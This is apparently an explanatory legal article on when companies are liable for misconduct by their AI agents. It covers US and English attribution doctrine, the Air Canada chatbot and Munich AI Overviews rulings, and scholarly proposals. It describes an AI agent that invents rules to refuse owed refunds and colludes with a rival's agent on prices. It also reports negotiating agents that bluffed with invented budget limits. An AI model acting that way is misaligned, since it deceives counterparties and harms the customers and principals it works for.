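# Corporate responsibility for misconduct by AI agents working inside firms

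## How the law makes a company answer for what is done in its name

Corporate responsibility is the part of the law that determines when a company must pay for a wrong or be punished for it. A company relies on people to sign its contracts, set its prices and turn down job applicants, so courts and legislatures have had to decide whose acts and states of mind to treat as the company's own, a step lawyers call attribution. The rules developed around people such as railway managers, purchasing clerks and salespeople. Companies now give some of the same work to AI agents, and it is unsettled who should be held responsible when an AI agent does something that would be misconduct if an employee did it.

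### What AI agents do inside firms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, payment systems or code, with little human review of each step. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, contrasts ordinary language models, which are "copilots" that produce text or images on request, with agents, which are "autopilots" that make a plan and carry it out. An employee who asks a model to draft a reply to a complaint still reads the draft and decides whether to send it. An agent can look up the order, decide how to resolve the complaint, and send a reply or a payment.

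The business uses Kolt lists include running whole sales pipelines, piloting new products and interviewing customers. LinkedIn sells a hiring assistant, and the payments company Stripe has built a framework for transactions among AI agents. The change has probably gone furthest in coding. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its own codebase. Anthropic makes Claude, so its adoption is at the far end of the range and is a poor guide to the average firm's. The same article describes a much smaller operation, an online business that one man built with his brother's help, using AI tools to set up the site, generate the advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted customers the wrong price, he honoured it.

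He did so by choice. Whether a company must do so is a legal question, and it usually involves two firms. The deployer uses an AI agent in its own business. The developer builds the AI model or the agent product and supplies it to deployers. Most of the law below concerns the deployer, because it is in the position the employer used to hold.

### Respondeat superior

US law holds companies liable mainly through respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), the rule that an employer answers for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their employment. That scope covers conduct close enough to their assigned work. A person suing for damages must show that an employee of the company, rather than, say, an outside contractor running a separate business, committed a wrong within that scope, but need not show that the company itself was careless. Federal criminal law also requires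 that the employee meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

It was not obvious that a company's liability for damages should extend to crime. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator on English law, wrote that a corporation could not commit a crime in its corporate capacity, though its members could. For federal law, the US Supreme Court departed from that view in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The case concerned pricing, which makes it a good starting point for AI agents too. In the spring of 1904 the railroad's published rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds, and the Elkins Act of 1903 made it an offence to use a rebate to carry goods for less. The railroad's general and assistant traffic managers wanted to keep one Detroit dealer from shipping by water, so they agreed by letter that the dealer should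 have a rate of 18 cents. The railroad charged the full rate and later refunded the difference. A jury convicted both the assistant traffic manager and the company on six counts. The court fined the manager $1,000 a count and the railroad $18,000 a count, a total of $108,000 for the railroad.

The railroad objected that the fine took money from innocent stockholders. It also argued that because no board could lawfully authorise a crime, a crime by its managers could not be an act of the company. The U.S. Supreme Court started from the civil rule that a company must pay for what its agents do in the course of their work, even when they act recklessly or against express orders. The two managers had authority to set rates, and the Court said it was going "only a step farther" by imputing their rate-setting to the company in order to punish it. The Court also reasoned that the railroad kept the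 business that the rebates won, and that laws against rebates had proved impossible to enforce while only individuals faced punishment.

The Court accepted that companies cannot commit some crimes at all, and limited its ruling to offences that consist in purposely doing what a statute forbids. Most crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. The railroad met this requirement because the Court attributed to it its managers' "knowledge and purposes" as well as their conduct.

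The Elkins Act stated expressly that an agent's act was also the carrier's. Later courts read the same rule into statutes that do not state it, and the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972) shows how far it reaches. Hotels, restaurants and their suppliers in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions. It asked suppliers to contribute one per cent of their sales to member hotels, and the hotels agreed to favour suppliers who paid and buy less from those who did not. This boycott violated the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. One of the hotel companies, Western International Hotels, had a policy of buying on price, quality and service alone. The manager of its Portland hotel and his assistant testified that they had twice told the purchasing agent not to take part. The agent admitted that he had nevertheless threatened a supplier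 with the loss of the hotel's business, out of personal anger at the supplier's representative.

The appeals court upheld the company's conviction, even though the jury had acquitted the hotel's manager. The trial judge had told the jury that acts within the scope of employment are those done "in the corporation's behalf in performance of the agent's general line of work", including acts that outsiders could reasonably assume the agent had authority to do. Contrary instructions did not take an act out of that scope. The purchasing agent's job was to buy supplies, and he had complete authority to choose suppliers.

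The Ninth Circuit based its reasoning on incentives. Owners press managers for profit, and managers press the people below them. Under that pressure, employees are least likely to take seriously instructions such as a general direction to obey antitrust law, because obeying it will probably cost the firm money. In a large decentralised firm it is also hard to find the individual responsible, while the firm keeps the gains. So a company could not escape liability by issuing instructions unless it also enforced them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". The court was interpreting a single statute, but the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a 2013 overview of federal law, gives it as the general federal rule that a company can be liable even when an employee acted against its instructions.

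The remaining condition, intent to benefit the company, is easier to meet than it sounds. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the manual that guides federal prosecutors, collects cases showing that the employee can have mixed motives and that the company need not have gained anything. In a 1985 prosecution, the company argued that its employee had acted only out of ambition to climb the corporate ladder. The court answered that his advancement depended on the company's doing well, so he had acted partly for the company. The condition concerns what the employee was trying to do, and it exists to protect a company from answering for people who were working against it or purely for themselves. Applying it therefore requires someone whose motives a jury can examine.

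The law also treats a company as knowing what an employee learned within the scope of the job, and courts will convict it of offences that require specific intent based on that employee's intent. The Congressional Research Service describes the law as less certain when no single employee knew enough and prosecutors want to combine what several of them knew, an approach called collective knowledge.

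Taken literally, these rules would make a large company a criminal whenever one junior employee broke the law at work hoping to please the boss. Prosecutors limit the rules' reach by choosing which cases to bring. The Department of Justice tells them to weigh, among other things, how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether management condoned it, and whether the company had an effective compliance programme, meaning the rules, training, monitoring, reporting channels and discipline meant to prevent and detect offences. These factors are reasons for leniency, but they do not give the company a defence at trial.

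### England's route through senior managers

In English civil law, as in American, an employer is vicariously liable for the wrongs of ordinary employees. English criminal law was narrower. For most offences that require a guilty mind, prosecutors had to show that someone who represented the company's "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) traces this doctrine to a 1915 House of Lords decision. Hardly anyone below the board of a large firm fits the description, so larger companies were harder to convict.

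Parliament has loosened the test in two steps, as described in HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. Since 26 December 2023, companies have been liable for economic crimes, such as fraud, committed by a senior manager. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the senior-manager test to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. The manager must have acted within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, this means prosecutors must show that the act was of a type the manager generally had authority to perform, but not that the company knew of or approved the conduct. Prosecutors can still use the old directing-mind test instead.

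Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their function. According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the term is likely to cover people who play a significant role in deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities are run, and people who actually manage those activities. A railroad's general traffic manager might well qualify. The purchasing agent of a single hotel in Portland almost certainly would not, so on the facts of the Hilton case an English prosecutor would have had to look for someone more senior and might have found nobody.

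In one respect, though, the English rule is wider than the American one. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) points out that a company can be guilty even where it was the victim of its own senior manager's offence. The American requirement of intent to benefit the company is meant to prevent that result. The Act also doesn't allow a company to defend itself by showing that it had good compliance procedures.

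An AI agent fits badly into this scheme. It may have the actual influence over decisions that Osborne Clarke says matters more than title, for example if it sets every price in a chain of shops. But the definition, as Withers describes it, is about individuals, so a prosecutor would still need a human manager who had committed the offence.

### Which kind of liability, and whose

Much disagreement about AI agents comes from people thinking of different kinds of liability. In a civil case, the injured person sues, usually for money, and has to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities. A regulator acts for the public, using orders and penalties under a particular statute, and many regulatory duties apply whether or not anyone meant to break them. A criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious offences, mens rea (a guilty state of mind). Courts can't jail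 a company, but they can fine it, put it on probation, order it to pay restitution and confiscate its property. A conviction can also shut it out of some lines of business. Federal prosecutors have to consider whether a civil or regulatory remedy would be adequate before they charge a company, so the three kinds of liability are partly substitutes.

The state of mind that a claimant or prosecutor must prove makes the largest difference for AI agents. If a rule imposes liability for a bad result or for carelessness, it may not matter much that software took the last step. Petrin finds existing civil doctrines broadly adaptable for this reason, but sees weak points in rules that require knowledge, intent, or fault by one identifiable person.

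The company's liability is also separate from that of the people who run it. Directors do not become guilty of anything because their company pays a fine, and they are not protected if it pleads guilty. The Department of Justice requires a separate evaluation of every individual who may be liable, because a company "can act only through individuals". Officers and employees are liable for crimes they commit, crimes they help or order others to commit, and the foreseeable crimes of their fellow conspirators. An official is rarely liable for a crime without having taken part in it or known about it. According to the Congressional Research Service, this happens only in public-welfare regulation, when an official responsible for preventing an offence failed to prevent it.

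Directors also owe duties to the company. After a scandal, shareholders may bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. Directors rely on the business judgment rule, which keeps courts from second-guessing decisions they made honestly, on proper information and without a conflict of interest. Claimants more often rely on the duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a reporting system in good faith and respond to its warnings. A company can therefore be liable to a customer without its directors being liable, and vice versa.

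### A computer program is not an agent in law

Respondeat superior requires an agent, and at common law an agent is a person. The standard US statement is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not law, but courts rely on it heavily. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person shows that they want another to act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees. A program, unlike a company, cannot be a person in this sense. According to a comment in the Restatement, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

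That sentence opens with the words "At present", which Kolt reads as leaving room for a different rule if the technology changes. Kolt adds that the Restatement cites one article in support and omits earlier scholarship on the other side. One of the omitted articles, from 1997, argued that when someone uses a computer as they would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Other scholars have defended the Restatement's position, some because they see no recognisable agency relationship between a "principal" and a piece of software. As of May 2026, Petrin saw no inclination among courts or legislatures to treat AI systems as legal agents.

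The word "agent" can cause confusion because it means different things in computer science and law. Desai and Riedl explain that an agent in computer science is a tool that augments what its user can do. A legal agent extends the legal personality of the principal, so the agent's signature binds the principal and the agent's knowledge can count as the principal's. Software companies that advertise "agents" are using the computer science term, and the label does not determine the software's legal status.

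For most of the history of computing, the Restatement's position caused little trouble, because someone at the company had chosen either the act or the fixed rule that produced it. If a clerk types the wrong price into a till, the till is an instrument and the mistake is the clerk's, which respondeat superior attributes to the shop. An AI agent, however, receives a goal and picks the means, which may be something no one at the company chose, expected or knew about. Respondeat superior cannot attribute the agent's choice to the company, since the agent is not a person, and there may be no employee's choice to attribute instead. Petrin writes that in systems that derive all corporate fault from human fault, liability fails if no one can establish a human wrong.

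Lawyers call it a responsibility gap when harm occurs but no person or company can be held legally responsible. How often this will happen is disputed. Petrin expects it to be rare, because harm from AI usually results from a company's failure to design, test, select or supervise the system properly. He allows for two exceptions: unforeseeable harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care, and offences that require intent or knowledge that no human or company behind the AI had.

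### The retailer's agent

A hypothetical case shows how these rules apply together. A retailer puts an AI agent in charge of both prices and refunds and tells it to maximise margin. The agent then does two things that no person told it to do. It starts refusing refunds to customers who are entitled to them, under a policy it invented, and it agrees by email with a rival retailer's AI agent that neither will price below a set floor.

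If employees had done these things, liability under US law would be fairly quick to determine. A refund clerk who made up a policy would have been doing assigned work, though badly, and saving the retailer money, so the retailer would owe the customers their refunds. A consumer protection agency might also investigate. A pricing manager who agreed a price floor with a competitor would have used authority over prices unlawfully to win the company an advantage, much as the traffic managers of 1904 did. Price-fixing between competitors is a crime under the Sherman Act. The law would attribute the manager's purpose to the retailer, and a head office memo forbidding such deals would be no defence. In England, a criminal charge against the retailer would depend on whether the manager was senior enough.

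With the AI agent in their place, the retailer's liability is easier to establish for the refunds than for the price floor. The retailer owed the refunds under its own promise or a statute, and a customer who sues for the money does not need to prove what anyone was thinking. Setting prices was the agent's assigned work, so scope of employment would be simple to show for the price floor if the agent were an employee. A person did give an instruction meant to make the retailer a profit, but that person agreed to nothing with the rival. The only "party" at the retailer that did agree was the agent, which the Restatement treats as an instrument, so a prosecutor who has to prove a guilty mind would have to find one elsewhere.

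Lawyers and scholars have proposed four main ways of dealing with such a case:

- The AI agent is a tool. The retailer answers for what it does with its tools, and existing law is enough.
- The AI agent should count as an employee, so that the retailer answers for its acts as it would for a clerk's.
- Courts should judge the retailer's own precautions, including how it chose, instructed, tested and watched the agent.
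- The AI agent should bear legal duties itself, so that the law can call its conduct unlawful even when no person at the retailer did wrong.

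## The view that AI agents are tools and existing law suffices

The simplest of the four views is that the retailer's agent requires no new law. The retailer chose the software, told it to maximise margin, connected it to the price list and the refund system, and kept the extra money. On this view, a company that does all this is responsible for what follows, just as if it had printed the wrong price on a label, and the agent's refusal of a refund counts as the company's own.

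Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took this view at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He objected to companies describing AI agents in human terms, which he saw as a way to avoid liability for results they had caused. Bolt's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, reported the speech as a warning about "rogue" AI. Ferguson also said that it was too early for new laws, and that Congress should consider them only if product liability and consumer protection law proved inadequate. The speech has no legal force, but the FTC enforces consumer protection law and is already investigating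 several AI developers.

The best argument for the view is probably about incentives. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, points out that a company is liable for inaccurate summaries by writers it employs, and that contracts its human representatives sign in its name bind it. If the company could escape liability by giving the same work to software, it would have a reason to replace its staff even where the software did the job worse. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about the Portland hotel.

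### False statements by chatbots and search engines

The best-known ruling concerns incorrect information from an airline's chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to a chatbot on the site, travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid about $1,630 for flights there and back and applied for the discount within a week of the first booking. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

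Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Schneier and others quote the separate-entity phrase as the airline's, but it is Rivers's paraphrase of an argument the airline never explained. Rivers answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

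The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless as well as wrong. Rivers needed very little evidence to find carelessness. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the decision does not discuss how the airline had chosen or tested it. Rivers found the airline careless because two parts of its website contradicted each other and it could not explain why a customer should trust one over the other. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. An employee represented the airline, which did not file the contract terms it relied on, so the decision is a poor guide to how a well-defended company would fare.

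A German court went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested the extra word. The overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies it had no connection with. The first source listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February. Google directed them to an online form and three weeks later asked for more information.

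The Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) granted an interim injunction against Google on 28 May, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It rejected Google's argument that it only displayed other people's information automatically and so had to act only once someone had pointed out an obvious violation. Germany's highest civil court had given ordinary search engines that protection because they cannot check every page they link to and the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court refused to extend it to Google's AI overview, which had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have compared the overview with those pages without contacting anyone. The court attributed the results to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.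 Under the German rule on injunctions, it did not matter whether Google had been at fault.

Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which makes a complete statement to someone who reads nothing else, so the newspaper is liable for it even if the article would have corrected it. The court was also concerned about a responsibility gap. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had not made the false statements, so if Google were liable only for obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones would have nobody to sue. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, remarks that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary. Google announced in June that it would appeal (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026).

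Part of the judgment points to a limit of the tool view. In balancing the publishers' reputation against Google's freedom of expression, the court gave Google's freedom little weight because the opinions in the overview came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction. So the court treated the statement as Google's without supposing that anyone at Google believed it. This is enough for an injunction, but it would not help a prosecutor who had to prove what the company knew or intended.

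Liability without fault could also be expensive. Schneier multiplies an error rate of about 10% by 5 trillion searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The true figure is lower, since the calculation assumes that every search produces an overview. He accepts that the ruling could be devastating for the product, but thinks it would be good if Google had to make harmful errors very rare. At the hearing Google argued that such liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but the court found that Google had not substantiated this.

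An American court reached a different result in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a suit over allegedly defamatory statements generated by ChatGPT. In May 2025 the Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial. In Petrin's view, this court and the tribunal in *Moffatt* both treated the output as the company's, and then asked what the company itself had done or failed to do. Courts have declined to make developers strictly liable merely for releasing a system they know can make mistakes, and have looked at warnings, disclaimers and the care taken to reduce errors. The Munich court, by contrast, noted that the overview gave no sign that it might be unreliable.

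The tool view has two versions, which differ on whether a careful company is liable. In the Munich version, the output is the company's own statement, and the company's care is irrelevant. In the version that *Moffatt* and *Walters* support, the company is liable only if it was careless in building or using the tool. Under respondeat superior, care is no defense for an employer. On the second version, a customer could therefore be worse off when software makes a mistake than when a clerk makes the same one, which is the result Schneier wants to avoid.

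### Contracts and the defence of autonomy

Chatbots and search summaries only produce text, but US contract law has also had rules for software that acts since at least 2000, when Congress passed the E-SIGN Act. Most states have a similar statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. E-SIGN defines an "electronic agent" to include any computer program used "independently to initiate an action" without a person reviewing it at the time, and the law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this definition is broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the Act, a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the party to be bound.

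Under the Act, a retailer cannot escape a contract merely by showing that no human looked at it, but that proviso leaves the courts to decide the hardest question, which is when the software's action counts as the retailer's. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would apply ordinary agency principles and ask whether the company deployed the system for this type of transaction and whether the system stayed within its authority. The company's decision to deploy the system supplies the intent that contract law requires. If the instruction was broad, such as "optimize pricing", they think the company should bear more of the risk, because it chose to delegate the discretion and usually knows the system better than the other party.

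They also rely on apparent authority, the rule that a company must honour a deal if its own conduct led an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent had authority to make it. Petrin is more sceptical about applying this rule to AI, because there are no precedents for treating a non-person as an agent and because it may be hard to show that reliance on the AI was reasonable. *Moffatt* suggests that the second difficulty is manageable for consumers, since Rivers found it reasonable to believe the chatbot even though the correct policy was one click away.

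A pending US case shows that treating an AI agent as a mere tool does not always settle the legal question. According to Baker McKenzie, a major online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that entered password-protected parts of the marketplace's site through customers' accounts. If the agent were simply the customer's tool, the customer's permission to use the account might be expected to cover it. A district court rejected that argument at a preliminary stage and ordered the agent off the site. The order is on hold pending appeal.

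California has gone furthest in writing the tool view into statute. Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, no existing statute expressly dealt with autonomy as a defence.

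The statute is simple, but it is not yet clear how powerful it will be. It applies only to civil claims and does not by itself make anyone liable. A plaintiff suing for negligence must still prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. The statute expressly keeps all other affirmative defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and whether someone else was partly to blame. A retailer cannot argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that no reasonable retailer would have foreseen what the agent did, or that the developer was at fault. If the agent's conduct surprised everyone, much the same evidence would support the permitted argument about foreseeability and the forbidden one about autonomy, so a lot will depend on how strictly judges separate the two.

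### Attribution without legal personality

If an AI agent is not a legal person, and nobody at the company chose what it did, it may seem odd to call the result the company's act. Gervais and Nay offer the most developed answer. They separate three issues that people often run together:

- Status is about whether an AI system is a legal person, with rights and duties of its own.
- Attribution is about whose conduct, and whose intent, the law should take the system's behaviour to be for a given purpose.
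- Governance is about the practical means of managing risk and compensating victims, such as liability rules, regulation and insurance.

Gervais and Nay oppose legal personality for AI but argue that courts can still attribute its conduct to people and companies. The law already attributes intent to companies, which have no minds. Even with human beings, it often ignores what a person was really thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a device for allocating responsibility, and that courts can use it without deciding whether a machine has a mind.

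Gervais and Nay reject the objection that this makes the AI a legal person in all but name. They argue that attribution works one doctrine at a time, so a finding in a tort case (a civil claim for a wrong such as negligence) does not settle criminal guilt. Attribution also leaves responsibility with a human being or company and gives the AI no right to sue or own property. They compare AI to animals, which also pursue goals and adapt to circumstances. Courts make owners pay for some of the harm their animals do without asking what the animals intended. The case for treating AI this way is stronger in one respect, because people design AI systems and set their objectives.

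To decide when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, Gervais and Nay propose five factors:

- autonomy and initiative, or how far the system chose its own means without a person directing it at the time;
- goal persistence, or whether it kept pursuing an objective and adapted when it met obstacles;
- inducement of reliance, or whether its design led people to trust it;
- opacity, or how hard it is for anyone to reconstruct why it acted as it did;
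- deployment context, with a lower threshold in areas such as finance and healthcare, or where users are vulnerable.

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to show that current systems display some of these features. In one, an AI agent had to build a working server with a login system while the experiment introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. In fifty trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, two AI agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times, with general aims but no script. They reached agreement every time. They also invented budget limits and cost constraints, although their instructions did not mention bluffing. Gervais and Nay infer that deception of this kind is a predictable result of telling an agent to get a good deal, which makes it harder for a deployer to claim to be surprised by it. The evidence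 is fairly limited, since each experiment used a single type of task and an AI coding tool designed and ran both with little human direction. Still, the negotiation result is a concern for a retailer that tells an agent to maximise margin and then lets it email competitors.

The factors would do little to distinguish one case from another. Almost any AI agent has autonomy, persistence and some opacity, so a court would rely mostly on the other two factors, and Gervais and Nay do not say how much weight each should have. They also concede more than a strict defender of existing law would. They accept that present doctrines need some modification, and that fault-based liability will often be insufficient when systems are opaque and widely used. They call criminal law "the least tractable domain" for harm caused by AI.

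### Where the authorities run out

Petrin's survey of the case law is the best evidence that courts can manage with existing law. He finds that courts examine how the organisation designed and controlled the system, managed its risks and delegated decisions to it, rather than whether the AI's own actions were wrongful. This approach extends beyond false statements. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a teenager's suicide and later settled, a federal court found that releasing a chatbot had created a foreseeable risk of harm, and that the companies behind it therefore owed a duty to take precautions. Petrin regards this as the traditional approach to injuries caused by machines, in which courts judge the conduct of the maker or owner.

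The survey is good evidence about the cases it covers, but those cases were relatively favourable to the tool view. Most concern statements or injuries to consumers, and the claimant did not have to prove that anyone meant to do wrong. Moffatt had to prove carelessness, and the Munich publishers did not even have to prove that. In contract cases, courts look at what a party appeared to intend. Courts in such cases did not need to ask whether the AI had done wrong or what it had intended, so the cases do not show that courts could avoid these questions when an offence requires a particular state of mind. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem at a Senate hearing shortly after Ferguson's speech, about hacking laws that require intentional access to a computer.

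Ferguson's remark has the same limitation. It describes a tool that does what someone tells it to do. That fits a company that instructs an AI agent to refuse valid refund requests, but it fits less well when the instruction was lawful and the agent found an unlawful way to carry it out.

For the refunds in the running example, the view nevertheless gives a clear and satisfactory answer. A policy invented by the retailer's software does not change what the retailer owes, any more than a mistake on its website would. In California, the retailer could not argue in its defense that the agent acted autonomously. An agency such as the FTC could treat false statements about refund rights as the retailer's own deception. There is some doubt only about further losses, such as high interest on money a customer had to borrow while waiting for the refund. To recover these, the customer might have to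 prove that the retailer was careless in choosing or supervising the agent, and *Walters* shows that such a claim can fail.

In the price floor case, this view treats the agent's emails to the rival and the prices it set as the retailer's own. It would also be awkward for the retailer to enforce supply contracts its agent makes while denying that the agent can make agreements. This would help customers who overpaid and sued for damages, though none of the rulings above decides whether two AI agents can form the kind of agreement that antitrust law forbids. A criminal charge would be harder to prove because the view does not establish a state of mind, and no person at the retailer agreed to anything. Gervais and Nay suggest asking whether someone knew of a serious risk and deployed the agent anyway. That might show recklessness about what the agent would do, but not that anyone at the retailer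 meant to fix prices.

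## The view that AI agents should count as employees

If a human pricing manager had agreed to the price floor, prosecutors could charge the retailer without much difficulty. On the employee view, the retailer should be just as easy to charge when software does the manager's job. Courts would treat the AI agent as an employee and apply respondeat superior as they do for human staff.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has done most to develop this view. US law defines a company's misconduct through the misconduct of its employees. If the law stays the same, he wrote on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), automation will "increasingly immunize corporations from most civil and criminal liability". "Most" seems too strong, since Air Canada had to pay Moffatt for what its chatbot told him. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis added that some companies had already found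 the loophole and were automating quickly to limit their liability. Lower labour costs would also explain this behaviour, so the motive is hard to establish, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a company that automates purely to save money still escapes liability it used to bear.

Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, illustrates the problem with the death of Wanda Holbrook. In 2015 an assembly robot at the car plant where she worked bypassed its safety protocols, entered an unauthorised area and crushed her head. Her husband sued five robotics companies. He could not simply argue that one of them had killed her, so he had to look for an earlier careless act that had led indirectly to her death. One company won summary judgment, and when Diamantis wrote, none of the others had settled.

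### Control and benefit

Diamantis observes that most liability requires a harmful act and a defective state of mind, and that the law regards only people as capable of either. He rejects making algorithms legal persons because Congress is unlikely to rewrite so much law, an algorithm cannot be jailed and has no money to pay with, and a legal person might sue as well as be sued. He prefers to build on the existing law of companies, which are already legal persons and act through others. He says the law treats employees' conduct as the company's because the company controls them, benefits from their work and is best placed to correct them. He argues that the same is true of the algorithms a company runs.

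Diamantis defines an "employed algorithm" as one over which a company exercises substantial control and from which it derives substantial benefits. If an employed algorithm causes civil or criminal harm, the company would be liable as if a human employee had done the same thing. Diamantis examined control and benefit as separate tests before combining them. Either test alone would make the wrong firms liable. Benefit alone would make a shop answerable for a search engine that happened to send it customers, and control alone could reach an outside engineer who can shut down a client's pricing system but gains nothing from its prices.

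This definition depends on what the algorithm does for the company, not on what it is called. Courts already define human employment this way in some contexts. In *Barfield v. New York City Health and Hospitals Corporation* (2008), for example, a federal appeals court looked at the "economic reality" of the working relationship. Brady cites the case in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, an essay on the NYU Journal of Law and Business website that is otherwise critical of the employee view.

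The retailer's agent would easily pass both tests, since the retailer directs it, can switch it off and keeps the extra margin. A company that rents an agent running on the developer's servers has less control over it, so the company and the developer might both count as its employer.

### What the company knows and intends

Even if the law treats an algorithm's conduct as the company's, it must still determine the company's state of mind. Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, applies philosophy's extended mind thesis to companies. The thesis holds that a mind includes any system that helps enough with thinking, even one outside the skull. Someone who keeps every phone number in a card index can be said to know the numbers, because the index does what memory would otherwise do. Diamantis argues that the law must sometimes treat a company as if it "knows" the information on its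 servers and "intends" the decisions its automated systems reach.

The word "sometimes" is necessary because a large company stores far more than anyone could read. If everything on its servers counted as knowledge, the retailer would know of every defect a customer had ever mentioned in an email. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) tries to make the idea more precise by developing formal measures of corporate knowledge that auditors could produce and courts could examine.

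Diamantis proposes inferring guilty states of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, whether people or algorithms caused the harm. Juries already do something similar with people, since nobody can observe an intention directly. A lender that turns down one qualified applicant from a minority group may have made a mistake, but that explanation becomes less plausible if it turns down hundreds while accepting similar applicants from other groups.

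This inference is weaker for software, however. Repetition is good evidence about people because their honest mistakes tend to vary, whereas a program with one faulty setting can make the same mistake ten thousand times. A court would probably need more evidence, such as signs that the agent changed its approach when it met an obstacle, or that the company left it running after complaints. Whether such evidence could satisfy existing criminal law is a separate problem for every view of AI agents.

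### Lior's servant analogy

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, reaches a similar result for civil damages. She describes AI systems as "judgment-proof" agents, lawyers' term for people who are not worth suing because they cannot pay. The victim of a penniless employee can sue the employer, and she thinks the victim of an AI system should likewise be able to sue the person or company behind it, without proving carelessness. The AI system has no rights or duties and is not a party to the case. Lior argues that the rival comparisons, such as treating AI as a product, an animal or an "electronic person", also leave a human or company legally responsible.

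Lior then compares AI with the criteria for a "servant", the traditional term for an employee, in the older Restatement (Second) of Agency. These include how much control the employer has over the details of the work, whether people in that occupation usually work under direction, how much skill the job requires, how long it lasts, and whether the parties believe they are creating an employment relationship. She concludes that AI meets the vast majority of these criteria, partly because it does not choose its own tasks.

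That conclusion fits current AI agents less well than the systems of 2020. The retailer's agent chose the details of its task, though not the task itself, and Lior distinguishes servants from other agents by their lesser discretion. The criterion about the parties' beliefs is also hard to apply to a program.

Lior concedes that there is "something inherently false about this analogy" and writes that its value lies in the legal result. She also acknowledges the argument that lawmakers could impose strict liability directly, without the analogy. She answers that judges are not technical experts and need familiar comparisons to reason about new technology. She still argued for agency law five years later, in a podcast with Kevin Frazier (Frazier and Lior (2025), in *Scaling Laws*). For damages, though, a strict liability statute would work just as well. The employee view is more useful where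 liability depends on a state of mind, an issue that Diamantis tries to address and Lior's article does not cover.

### Assigned work and independent conduct

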